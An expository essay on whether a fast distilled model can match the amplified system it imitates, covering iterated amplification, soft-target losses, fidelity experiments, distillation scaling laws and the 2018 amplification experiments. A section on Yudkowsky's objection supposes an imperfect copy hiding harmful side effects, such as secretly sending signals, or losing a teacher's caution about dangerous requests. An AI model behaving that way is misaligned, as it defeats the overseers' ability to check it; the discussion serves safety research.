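# Whether a fast distilled model can match the amplified system it imitates

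## Amplified systems, distilled models and what counts as a match

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another system, the teacher. The teacher is often a larger network, but it can also be an amplified system, which is a model combined with a procedure that calls it many times to get better answers than one call gives. The procedure may be a tree of subquestions, a search through possible moves, or a team of agents working on one job. Amplified systems are slow and expensive to run, so a student that gave the same answers directly would be very valuable. It would also matter for AI safety, because one proposal for training very capable models safely is to amplify and distill the same model repeatedly.

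Paul Christiano, who made that proposal, gave a small example of amplification in *Capability amplification* (2016). A question-answering model cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person who has twenty seconds asks it three easier questions: how to quantify solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and how much sugar does. The model replies that one measures the amount that dissolves in a fixed quantity of water, then gives 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. The person compares the figures and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

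To distil this system, a trainer stores the original question with the final answer, discards the subquestions and trains a student model on the pair. With enough pairs, the student should answer such questions directly. But the pair doesn't show how 360 grams and 2 kilograms lead to "six times". The student may learn a general way of comparing solubilities or may memorise a fact about sugar, and nobody could tell which from this one question.

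### The amplification and distillation loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. They write X for the model, H for a human expert, and Amplify(X), with a superscript H, for the expert working with several copies of X. The expert picks a subquestion, X answers it, and after a fixed number of such exchanges the expert writes a final answer. Training then goes round a loop:

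1. Draw a question Q and let Amplify(X) work out an answer A.
2. Train X to produce A from Q alone.
3. Put the improved X inside Amplify(X) in place of the old one, and start again.

In symbols, the next X is Distill(Amplify(X)). At first X answers at random and gives the expert no useful help, so it can learn only the answers that the expert finds unaided. Once X has learned those, the expert can combine them into slightly harder answers, which X then learns. Because human time is scarce, a second model learns to imitate how the expert chooses subquestions and combines subanswers, and it generates the training data for X. The finished student does not retain the tree of subquestions. Christiano and colleagues expected it to reach its answers by its own procedure, which might treat a problem as a whole even though the expert had split it up.

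Amplification alone would also improve the answers, but the number of calls soon becomes impractical. Suppose that every question splits into three subquestions at each level, and each node of the tree takes one call. A tree with n levels of splitting then needs 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3ⁿ calls, or (3ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/2. Two levels take 13 calls, ten take 88,573, and twenty take more than five billion. Christiano called such computations "exponentially expensive" in *Capability amplification*, and OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) makes the same point about piecing a large solution together from small deductions by hand.

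With distillation after every level, the three subquestions go to a student already trained to imitate the levels below, so each training answer takes four calls at any depth. Each round of training still needs a great many of these answers, but the total number of calls grows with the number of rounds instead of tripling each time. Ten rounds can replace the ten-level tree if the student copies the amplified system well in each round.

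### Forward passes, calls and training targets

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The formula is divided into layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. Running an input through the layers once is called a forward pass. The designer fixes the number of layers before training, so a forward pass has the same number of sequential steps however hard the question is. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, used six layers to read the background facts, three more to process a question, and a small component to write out the answer.

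A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One forward pass gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes. Many models first write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text they can refer back to as they continue. This lets the computation take many more steps in sequence than a single pass can. A single call to such a model may produce 5,000 tokens of reasoning before the answer, which takes 5,000 forward passes in a row.

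"Fast" is therefore ambiguous. A student that replaces fifty calls with one long call saves some computation but can still work step by step. In the solubility example, it could write down the two quantities and divide. A student that must name the more soluble substance in its first output token can't write out intermediate steps, so it must compute the answer within its layers. The first student's success is not evidence that the second could succeed.

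Training means adjusting the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the student's output is from its target. The simplest target is a hard label, one answer marked as correct. The usual loss is then the cross-entropy, −log s(y), where s(y) is the probability the student gives the label y. Soft targets are the teacher's probabilities for all the answers. If t(y) is the teacher's probability for y, the loss becomes −Σ t(y) log s(y), summed over all answers.

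Suppose the teacher gives "sugar" 0.7, "salt" 0.2 and "about equal" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With the hard label "sugar" and natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69, and it reaches zero only if the student becomes certain of sugar, which would make it more confident than the teacher. With soft targets, the loss is 0.89, and it reaches its minimum of 0.80 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Trainers can also adjust how much of the teacher's uncertainty the soft targets include by dividing the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 gives the less likely answers more weight.

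A tree of subquestions usually returns one answer and no probabilities, so getting soft targets from an amplified system may require running it many times on the same question. Training on text also allows the target to include the working. *Probing to Refine* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained students on the teacher's written reasoning followed by its answer, summing −log s over every token of both. The student in the solubility example, by contrast, is trained only on the teacher's final output.

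### Three standards of matching

The most common standard is equal accuracy on the training distribution. The trainer tests the student and the teacher on new questions of the same kind as the training questions and counts how many each gets right. This is a sensible test if the student will only be used on such questions, but it doesn't measure whether the two systems get the same questions right.

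That requires fidelity, meaning agreement answer by answer. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) distinguishes a student's ability to match its teacher's predictions from its performance on unseen data similar to its training data. It reports that a student can perform well without matching its teacher closely, even when it has the capacity to match perfectly. Perfect agreement would guarantee equal accuracy, but equally accurate models can still disagree often. If student and teacher each answer 80 questions out of 100 correctly but make their mistakes on different questions, they agree on only 60.

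Researchers usually measure fidelity as top-1 agreement, the share of questions on which the two systems prefer the same answer. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) used this measure in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* to study language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation raised the average performance of the smaller models by up to 10%, but on the mathematical tasks they found no statistically significant correlation between a student's accuracy and its agreement with the teacher. They also found that good students did not necessarily reproduce the teacher's written reasoning steps. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they compared the reasoning using BLEU, which counts overlapping strings of words, and a student that made the same argument in other words would score badly.

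*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) studied self-distillation, in which student and teacher have the same architecture, with a focus on small training sets. In this case, however, higher agreement with the teacher went with larger gains in accuracy, although agreement never reached 100%. Agreement may well help distillation work in some settings without being necessary in all of them. It can also matter for its own sake. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that compression, including distillation, can change a model's social biases in ways that ordinary performance scores do not show.

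The most demanding standard is equal performance on unfamiliar inputs. Tan and colleagues compared distilled models with their teacher on ordinary test questions and on altered versions of them, and found that the students generalised less well. They give the example of a student that can work out 5 − 2 = 3 but often fails on the inverse problem, 3 + 2 = 5. The comparison may overstate the gap, because the teacher, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, generated the altered questions and may have found them easier for that reason.

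A student's drop in score on new material is also hard to interpret without knowing how far its teacher's score dropped. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter teacher scored 69.4 and 88.8 on two familiar sets of mathematics problems, but between 36.5 and 45 on three sets from outside the training domain. The scores fell partly because the problems were unfamiliar and partly because they were harder, with some taken from olympiads. A student whose score fell by thirty points on those three sets might have lost nothing relative to its teacher.

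*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that distillation during pretraining, the first and largest phase of a language model's training, improves results on unfamiliar text more easily than on familiar text. With one small teacher, the student's prediction of familiar text got 0.3% worse and its prediction of unfamiliar text got 1.6% better. The comparison is with the same student trained without distillation, so the result need not contradict Tan and colleagues. A teacher can improve a student's results on unfamiliar text and still do much better on it than the student.

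### A moving target

In an iterated scheme, whether the student matches the amplified system depends on which amplified system is meant, because every improvement in X also improves Amplify(X). Suppose a model scores 50% alone and 60% when amplified. Training on the amplified answers brings it to 58%, and amplifying this better model gives 67%. The new student has nearly matched the system it copied but trails its own amplified version by nine points. Another round might take it to 65%, which is above the original amplified system but still below the 67% system it was just trained to imitate. It can therefore be true of the same training run that the student overtook the original amplified system and that it never catches the latest one.

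Christiano already had this picture in mind in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), where he used the Go program AlphaGo Zero as his model. Its network learned to predict the moves that its own search would choose, and he wrote that the trained policy "chases this moving target". Christiano and colleagues required only that collaboration between copies of X help "at all", even if it was inefficient. If ten copies together did 10% better than one, that was enough for a useful training signal.

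The requirement on distillation is similarly modest, at least for a single round. If amplification adds *a* points and distillation loses *d* of them, the model improves as long as *a* is larger than *d*. In the invented figures, *a* is 10 and *d* is 2. The student does not have to equal its teacher, but it must keep part of the gain in every round and across a broad range of questions, since the expert will use it to answer subquestions that no user would ask.

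The student's progress can stop for two reasons. Amplification may stop helping, so that Amplify(X) and X give the same answers and there is no improvement left to copy. Christiano described AlphaGo Zero's training as converging towards a fixed point of this sort. Or the amplified system may still be better, but the student fails to learn the improvement. The student's score is flat in both cases, so someone has to keep running the slower amplified system alongside the student to tell them apart.

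Ajeya Cotra, who summarised Christiano's scheme for other researchers, stated the stronger hope that the resulting AI would remain aligned with its user's interests and also have state-of-the-art performance at runtime. She was optimistic about running costs because the distilled agent is just another learned model, trained by an unusual procedure, and should cost no more to run than any other.

On a close reading, Cotra's hope requires the student to be as good as the best rival that people could run at a similar price, not to equal its own amplified version. If the rivals are single models, a student somewhat worse than its teacher may be good enough. If the rivals use search or teams of agents at runtime, the student must retain much more of the amplified system's ability, or its owners must amplify it again when they use it. Cotra allowed for amplifying it again, provided that any search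 or logic around the learned model also preserved alignment and kept up performance. The safety half of the hope depends on more than average accuracy, because trust in the slow, supervised system extends to the fast one only where the fast one behaves the same way, including on inputs that nobody thought to train on.

### Four causes of a shortfall

There are four common explanations for why a student falls short of its teacher. The first is serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps that a computation must perform in sequence. The student fails if the task needs a longer chain than its forward passes provide. The second is capacity, which is how complex a function a network of a given size can represent. A student that is too small will fail however long it trains. The third is training data. The student may have been trained on too few examples, or the wrong ones, to reach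 the teacher's accuracy. The number of examples it needs is called the task's sample complexity. The fourth is supervision. The training target may leave out something the student needed, such as the teacher's probabilities or its intermediate steps.

Lack of computation is a general reason to expect a distilled model to fall somewhat short of the amplified system it imitates. Harth's *A guide to iterated amplification and debate* notes that each student has to predict a system that thinks for much longer than the student does, which is possible only where a quicker algorithm exists. An idealised, unlimited tree of people consulting one another could play perfect chess by searching every line of play, but no trained model could. This example does not isolate serial depth, though, because brute-force perfect chess needs an astronomical amount of total work as well as many sequential steps.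 Tasks such as multiplying a long list of permutations are cleaner theoretical cases, because the total work is small and the difficulty comes from the order of the steps.

An experiment can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. If more examples close the gap, the student lacked data, and if a wider network of the same depth closes it, the student lacked capacity. Serial depth and supervision are harder to separate. Letting a student write out its steps gives it more forward passes in a row, and training it to write them usually gives it a richer target as well, so an improvement could come from either. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a more direct test, which shows the student a controlled fraction of a correct solution and lets it continue from there. If the student still cannot finish when given most of the solution, showing it the steps does not fix its problem.

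Even a careful comparison can mislead, because a training run may fail to find weights that would have worked. If a student fails, that shows only that this network did not learn the task with these data and this training procedure. We would need a mathematical argument to show that no student of its size or depth could have learned it.

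## One network copying another

If the teacher is a single network and the student has at least as many layers, the student can perform as long a chain of steps as the teacher, so serial depth cannot explain a failure to copy it. If the two networks also have the same architecture, capacity cannot explain the failure either, because the student would be a perfect copy if it had the teacher's weights. Any shortfall must then come from the data, the targets or the training procedure. A student of an amplified system is likely to face these problems too, in addition to any limits of depth or capacity.

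### What soft targets carry

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and its usual loss function. It built on work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators, who had trained small models to imitate ensembles, groups of models that pool their predictions.

If z(y) is a network's raw score for class y, also called a logit, its probabilities at temperature τ are

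p_τ(y) = exp(z(y)/τ) / Σₖ exp(z(k)/τ)

where the sum runs over all the classes. If t_τ and s_τ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature τ, and c is the correct class, the student's loss is

L = −α log s₁(c) − (1 − α) τ² Σ t_τ(y) log s_τ(y)

The first term is the loss on the hard label, the second is the loss on the soft targets, and α sets the balance between them. The factor τ² offsets the drop in the second term's effect on the weights, which shrinks roughly as 1/τ² when the temperature rises. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

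Hinton and colleagues illustrate the value of soft targets with a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier is very unlikely to mistake it for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more probable than mistaking it for a carrot. Suppose the teacher's logits for car, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. The possible targets are then:

| Target | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
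| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft target, τ = 1 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.00005 |
| Soft target, τ = 4 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

A student might give "car" the same 0.9975 as the teacher but split the remainder evenly between truck and carrot. With the hard label, its loss equals that of a student that matches the teacher. With soft targets at τ = 1, its loss is only 0.0015 above the minimum, too little to affect training much. At τ = 4 the excess is 0.48, including the factor of 16, so training strongly pushes the student to learn that cars look more like trucks than like carrots.

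Hinton and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network with two layers of 800 units made 146 errors when trained on hard labels alone, but 74 when it also had to match the larger network's soft targets. They then trained the smaller network with every 3 removed from its training images. It misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its learned bias toward answering "3" was much too low. After they raised that bias, it misread only 14. The soft targets for other digits had evidently conveyed a good deal about what a 3 looks like.

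Soft targets can also replace training examples. Trained on 3% of the data, a speech recognition network correctly classified 44.5% of short stretches of sound with hard labels and 57.0% with soft targets. Training on the full dataset with hard labels gave 58.9%. The comparison slightly overstates how much the student learned from 3% of the data, because its soft targets came from a model trained on all the data and so carried some information from the missing 97%.

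Lanzillotta and colleagues found the same pattern in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a student trained on a tenth of the images reached 35% accuracy from ordinary labels and 61% from its teacher's probabilities for each class. With all the images, distillation added only two percentage points. Replacing the teacher's probabilities with its single most probable answer consistently reduced the gain, especially when data were scarce. This is a concern for amplified systems because most of them return only one answer, though some return more, such as a chess engine that scores every possible move.

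### How closely a student copies an equal teacher

One might expect a student to become a near-perfect copy of its teacher if it can represent the teacher perfectly and has rich targets to learn from. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues tested this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, setting α to zero so that students learned only from their teachers.

One network has closely copied another in an easy case. Researchers trained a small five-layer network on 200 handwritten digits, then used it to label up to several hundred thousand more images for training a student with the same architecture. The two networks gave the same label on over 99% of test images.

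They then tested a 56-layer network on CIFAR-100, again with an identical student. Agreement on the test set stayed below 80%, even after they added 50,000 synthetic images to the training data. More data raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy, because the student had started out more accurate than its teacher and was becoming more like it.

Stanton and colleagues tested several possible causes. Limited capacity was already an unlikely cause, and roughly doubling the student's depth when copying an ensemble added only two or three points of agreement. The choice of images did not seem to be the main problem either. The team distorted the training images in various ways, blended pairs of them, and used photographs that the teacher had not trained on. The best of these students agreed with a five-network ensemble on 86% of test images, compared with 84.5% for standard image changes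 at the same temperature. As a control, the team trained students to copy a different teacher, and these often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own student did. Much of the measured agreement therefore came from two reasonably accurate models getting the same easy images right.

The clearest evidence came from the training images, where a student should match the teacher even if it has seen too few images to match it on new ones. With a 20-layer network, the student agreed with the teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. A different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, did worse.

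They next started the student's weights part of the way towards the teacher's. If θ_t is the teacher's final weights and θ_r a set of random ones, the student began at

θ_s = λθ_t + (1 − λ)θ_r

With λ at 0.25 or below, training converged to weights that disagreed substantially with the teacher. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights made no difference.

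So the network could represent a perfect solution, but training from a random start did not find it. None of the four usual explanations for a shortfall covers this failure, and an experimenter who looked only at test scores could easily mistake it for a lack of capacity or data. How far the result applies to today's language models is uncertain, because the experiments used small image and text classifiers. Training also sometimes finds an almost exact copy, as it did on the easy digit task.

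### Students that beat their teachers

Self-distillation, in which the teacher and student have the same architecture, often produces a student slightly better than its teacher, which is possible only if the student copies the teacher imperfectly. In one experiment by Stanton and colleagues, the two networks classified film reviews as positive or negative. The teacher was right on 79.4% of reviews and the student on 80.4%, yet they disagreed on 13.5%. Because there were only two labels, one network had to be right whenever they disagreed. The student therefore corrected the teacher on about 7.3% of all reviews and made new errors on about 6.3%, for a net gain of one percentage point.

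One proposed explanation is that soft targets help only by preventing overconfidence. Label smoothing does this without a teacher, by moving a little probability from the correct class to all the others equally. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) describes label smoothing as distillation from a teacher that gives every class the same probability whatever the input. Lanzillotta and colleagues compared the two methods on a tenth of CIFAR-100. Label smoothing added 0.4 points of accuracy and distillation added 25, so they rejected label smoothing as a full explanation. The comparison is much less decisive on the whole dataset, where most people had studied self-distillation, because the gains there were 0.5 and 2.1 points.

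A second explanation, illustrated by the BMW example, is that the teacher's small probabilities reveal which classes resemble each other. Hinton and colleagues now call this information "dark knowledge". A related proposal is that networks with different random starts learn to rely on different image features, such as wheels or headlights, and that a student picks up features from its teacher that it would have missed alone. In line with this, Lanzillotta and colleagues found that distilled image classifiers came to represent images more as their teachers did, although they had trained only on the teachers' outputs. But with language models, distilled students' representations were often less like the teacher's than those of students trained without a teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which distillation helped even when the teacher's ranking of the wrong classes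 was random, which dark knowledge cannot explain. Different mechanisms may well matter for different tasks.

Whether a closer copy is a better model seems to depend mostly on how much better the teacher is than a student trained without it. In self-distillation on the full dataset, teacher and student are about equal, and a student that fails to copy its teacher loses little accuracy. When the teacher was an ensemble, or had trained on far more data, closer agreement generally went with higher accuracy. An amplified system is useful as a teacher only if it is clearly better than the student, so fidelity to it should matter more than the self-distillation results suggest.

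A student may capture only part of an ensemble's advantage. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one network scored 74.8% and an ensemble of five scored 76.7%. A single student trained to imitate the ensemble reached 75.6%, less than half of the gain, while a student trained to imitate one network reached 75.3%. Hinton and colleagues kept more of the gain in speech recognition. Ten networks together raised accuracy from 58.9% to 61.1%, and one distilled network reached 60.8%. Ensemble members run in parallel, so serial depth is not a plausible reason for either shortfall.

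### A scaling law for distillation

These experiments compared a handful of networks. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how the result changes with the size of the student, the amount of data and the quality of the teacher. They trained language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs. It uses five quantities:

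- L_S is the student's loss when predicting real text, so lower is better.
- L_T is the teacher's loss on real text.
- N_S is the number of parameters in the student, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary.
- D_S is the number of tokens in the student's training data.
- L̃_S is the loss the student would reach through ordinary training on D_S tokens.

The law is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N_S^a + B/D_S^b)^g

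with fitted constants c₀ = 2.549, c₁ = 522.6, d₁ = 1.315, f₁ = 0.090, A = 2243, B = 24181, a = 0.321, b = 0.637 and g = 0.764. Everything after the first L_T is the student's shortfall. The last bracket shrinks as the student grows or trains on more tokens. The two factors before it make the shortfall larger as the teacher improves. The teacher's own size and training data do not appear, because they turned out to matter only through their effect on L_T. Predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses.

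Take a student with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. Ordinary training should bring its loss to 2.37. With distillation, the formula predicts:

| Teacher's loss | Student's loss | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2.32 | 0.12 |
| 2.0 | 2.28 | 0.28 |
| 1.8 | 2.26 | 0.46 |
| 1.6 | 2.26 | 0.66 |
| 1.4 | 2.35 | 0.95 |

As the teacher improves, the student at first improves too but falls further behind, and after a certain point it gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The last three rows are extrapolations, since even the largest model in the study, given the most data, would only get its loss down to about 1.9. But Busbridge and colleagues saw the reversal directly in some of their smaller students. Each time the teacher improved, the student's probabilities moved further from the teacher's, even when the student improved too.

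They offer a simple mathematical model of why this happens. Suppose the correct function gives a weight of 1 to each of four patterns, and training limits the combined size of the teacher's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) to 1.2. A teacher that can represent only the first two patterns gives each a weight of 0.85, and its error is 1.43. A teacher that can represent all four gives each a weight of 0.6, and its error is only 0.80. But the better teacher fits the last two patterns by giving less weight to the first two. A student that can represent only the first two therefore copies weights of 0.6 instead of 0.85, and its error rises from 1.43 to 1.52.

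Real networks have no such explicit limit, so this is more an analogy than a proof. But Busbridge and colleagues found the same reversal in small networks on an artificial task, including when they kept the teacher's size fixed and gave it more training data. "Capacity gap" is a slightly misleading name, since the gap depends on how much each model has learned as well as on its size. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size determines the best teacher size. Under the newer law, this is a special case that holds when every teacher has the most efficient balance of size and training data.

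With enough data, ordinary training produces a student at least as good as distillation does, because the choice of targets doesn't change what a network of that size can represent. Distillation is more efficient when the teacher already exists or has other uses and the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. If someone must train a teacher only to produce one student, it is better to use that computing power to train the student directly. This comparison assumes plenty of real text to learn from. A developer distilling an amplified system may have no other source of correct answers, which would rule out ordinary training.

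The law also applies to only one kind of distillation, in which the student sees the teacher's full probabilities for every token. Busbridge and colleagues expect similar behaviour when the student trains on text the teacher has written, but they did not test this. When they trained students on only the teacher's top choice for each token, the students became overconfident, and longer training made this worse. They also found that a temperature of 1 worked best, unlike the higher temperatures in Hinton's digit experiments. Many continuations of a sentence are reasonable, so a language model's probabilities are already spread out. The loss measures prediction of ordinary web text, and most of the models scored near chance on a test of school mathematics, so the law may not describe how well reasoning ability transfers.

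### Intermediate teachers

If a large difference in ability is the problem, training through a model of intermediate size might help. Yim, Ko and Bharadawaj (2026) tried this in *Beyond One-Step Distillation* with two older families of language models, GPT-2 and OPT. They scored each student by ROUGE-L, which measures how much the wording of its answers overlaps with human-written reference answers.

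| Route, by number of parameters | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| GPT-2: 1.5B → 120M | 24.6 |
| GPT-2: 1.5B → 760M → 120M | 27.2 |
| GPT-2: 1.5B → 760M → 340M → 120M | 24.1 |
| OPT: 13B → 1.3B | 26.7 |
| OPT: 13B → 6.7B → 1.3B | 30.6 |
| OPT: 13B → 6.7B → 2.7B → 1.3B | 30.5 |

One intermediate model helped in both families. The GPT-2 student came close to its original teacher's score of 27.6, and the OPT student passed its teacher's 29.2. A second intermediate model lowered the GPT-2 student's score below that of direct distillation, which contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that the method always helps. Yim and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate along the chain. On perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, both longer routes beat direct distillation, and the longer OPT route did best of all.

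The evidence is fairly thin. The test set had 500 questions, the paper reports no variation between repeated runs, and the longer routes include extra rounds of training. Word overlap is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Still, the results are relevant to iterated amplification, where each teacher is meant to be only somewhat better than the model it trains. Small steps may avoid the capacity gap in any single round but give errors more rounds to build up.

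### Exact imitation and superior ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, raised a more general objection to Christiano's scheme, arguing that imitating something exactly usually takes more ability than outperforming it. People are far more intelligent than pocket calculators, but nobody can imitate one without pencil and paper, because doing so requires all the calculator's abilities as well as one's own. Similarly, he thought it would be easier to build a Go program that could beat the historical master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar could not tell from Shusaku's.

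Exactness matters to Yudkowsky because it would solve a safety problem. If an AI is trained to produce programs that solve a Rubik's Cube, tests can confirm that they do, but it is much harder to confirm that they do nothing else, such as secretly sending out radio signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have that person's properties and no others. The safety of an inexact imitation depends on how it differs from the person. One that is just like the person but slightly less intelligent is probably still safe, but one that can merely pass for human in conversation could have any fault that the questioner cannot detect.

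Christiano agreed that exact imitation is implausible but said his approach does not depend on it. He expects imperfect copies to make many mistakes. He wants them to be less capable without pursuing harmful goals, so that their mistakes make the system less useful but not dangerous. He proposed that a more capable overseer with some access to the model's internal workings check its actions, and that researchers separately search for situations in which it would behave badly. He considered both hard unsolved problems and said he would largely expect his approach to fail if either proved impossible.

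The fidelity experiments support Yudkowsky's conclusion that copying a system exactly can be harder than outperforming it. The film-review student was more accurate than its teacher but disagreed with it on more than one review in eight. The experiments don't support his reason, though, because these students had the same architecture as their teachers and so needed no additional abilities to copy them. Near-exact copying is also sometimes easy, since the digit classifier agreed with its teacher on over 99% of images.

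Christiano's reply depends on which mistakes an imperfect copy makes, and the available evidence is not very reassuring. The student trained without any 3s made most of its errors on 3s. Busbridge and colleagues found that their small students had the most trouble matching the teacher where the teacher was most confident. If a teacher is also most confident when it refuses dangerous requests, a student could lose some of that caution with little change in its average accuracy. None of these experiments tested this, because their teachers only classified images, sounds and reviews or predicted text. Agreement rates count harmless and dangerous mistakes equally, so even a very high rate would not show that Christiano's condition holds.

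## The 2018 iterated amplification experiments

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five small problems from computer science. The student model received no correct answers to the questions it had to learn to answer. The networks were very small by current standards, and a short program replaced the human expert. OpenAI said the goal was to match ordinary supervised learning with less information, not to surpass it.

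### Five tasks and a hand-written expert

Each task has a set of questions about a context, which is a list of facts that changes from one example to the next. The table describes the largest version of each task and how the program, H, splits a question.

| Task | Context | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A permutation σ of 64 elements | Where does x end up after k applications of σ? | Apply half of the steps, then the other half | 7,000 |
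| Sequential assignments | A function f of two numbers, and 64 definitions such as x := 3 or x := f(y, z) | What is the value of x? | Evaluate y and z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | A value of −1, 0 or 1 for every string of six binary digits | What is the sum over all strings that match 0∗∗1∗∗? | Put 0 for the first asterisk, then 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | A network of 64 points and 128 one-way links | How far is it from s to t? | Find the first point on the path, then measure the rest | 24,000 |
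| Union find | 64 points joined into separate trees, with one labelled point in each | What is the label of the tree containing x? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |

H never reads the whole context, but it can request single facts from it, such as σ(x), and always receives the correct value. All other subquestions go to X, the student. Applying H's rules repeatedly without training would be an inefficient way to solve any of the five tasks. For instance, a wildcard question with six asterisks would need 64 lookups.

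The table simplifies the shortest-path program. To find the first point on a path, the program asks X that same question, then gets a second candidate by asking X again or picking a random neighbour. It rejects candidates that are not adjacent to the starting point and, if two remain, keeps the one that X reports to be closer. The subquestion is no smaller than the original question, so amplification here improves a guess by comparing it with another.

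As in the general method, a second network, H′, learned to imitate H and replaced H in producing X's training data. The copies of X inside the loop used weights averaged over roughly the last 1,000 training batches, because early trials suggested this made training more stable.

Training started with contexts of size 8. The size increased to a maximum of 64, rising whenever X predicted at least 85% of the answers in its current data. About half of the examples had the current maximum size, and most of the others were smaller. The networks trained on correct answers needed a similar curriculum to learn in a reasonable time.

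### One question, step by step

A permutation sends each element of a set to exactly one element of the same set. Suppose σ acts on eight elements and sends 1 to 5, 5 to 3, 3 to 8, 8 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 4, 4 to 6 and 6 back to 1. The question is σ¹³(1), the element reached from 1 after thirteen applications. H has one rule for even powers and one for odd powers:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

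Since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, the amplified system takes three steps:

1. H asks X for σ⁶(1), and X returns 4.
2. H asks X for σ⁶(4), and X returns 2.
3. H looks up σ(2) in the context and returns the result, 7.

X then trains on the eight facts, the question σ¹³(1) and the answer 7. The target does not include the intermediate values 4 and 2. X could supply those values because it had already trained on sixth powers, whose answers came from cubes. H can find a cube such as σ³(1) with three lookups, σ(1) = 5, σ(5) = 3 and σ(3) = 8. Without distillation, the full tree for σ¹³(1) would end in 13 lookups, and the tree for σ⁶³(1) would have 63 lookups and five levels of splitting.

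After training, X works without H. It uses only six encoder layers, which process the facts before any question arrives, and three decoder layers, which process the question. Its answer is only two symbols long, so it cannot write out intermediate results, such as the position after six or twelve applications.

Nine layers are enough in principle. If each encoder layer can perform one lookup for every element, six layers can join shorter jumps into longer ones to find where each element lands after 2, 3, 4, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 48 applications. Every k below 64 is the sum of a number from 0 to 3, a multiple of 4 from 0 to 12 and a multiple of 16 from 0 to 48, and the three decoder layers can make one jump for each part. For k = 13, the jumps are 1 and 12.

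X may have learned something quite different, but this method shows that serial depth need not have been an obstacle at size 64. A network of fixed depth still has too few layers once such problems become long enough. Reading the facts separately also made training about ten times faster, because X could answer up to 128 questions about a context after reading it once.

### Results against correct answers and against the teacher

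On all five tasks, X performed nearly as well as a network trained on correct answers and needed at most modestly more training steps. It used about twice as much computation per question, because producing the answers took roughly as much computation as learning from them. Each answer required calling both X and H′ between 3 and 10 times, but X trained on it about ten times before it was discarded. A separate worker produced the answers in parallel, so wall-clock training time stayed the same.

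Amplification needed far less outside help than supervised learning. It took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, while supervised learning took tens of millions of labelled examples. X learned from no fewer answers than the supervised network, since it trained for at least as many steps, but H′ and earlier versions of X supplied those answers.

X could nearly match supervised learning and still be less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. Christiano and colleagues compared X with the amplified system on permutation powering, measuring accuracy separately at each depth of splitting. Squares and cubes have depth 1, because H can compute them from lookups alone, and powers from 32 to 63 have depth 5. X was always less accurate than the amplified system at the same depth. The amplified system at one depth was slightly less accurate than X at the depth below, because it needed several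 correct answers from X to produce one of its own.

Christiano and colleagues attribute the first gap to X being trained to imitate the amplified system. A student trained by imitation can still beat its teacher, as the film-review student did. But here the amplified system soon answered nearly all depth-1 questions correctly, so it made almost no mistakes for X to improve on. The comparison doesn't identify the cause of the shortfall, because the team did not vary X's depth, width and training length separately.

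### Why decompositions are cheaper to learn than answers

The difference between thousands and tens of millions of examples is easiest to understand in permutation powering. H′ receives the exponent in binary, so it can halve it and round down by deleting the last digit, which turns 13 (1101) into 6 (110). The deleted digit determines whether a final single lookup is needed. H′ also has to copy x into the first subquestion and the first subanswer into the second. These rules are the same for every permutation, so H′ doesn't need to see σ.

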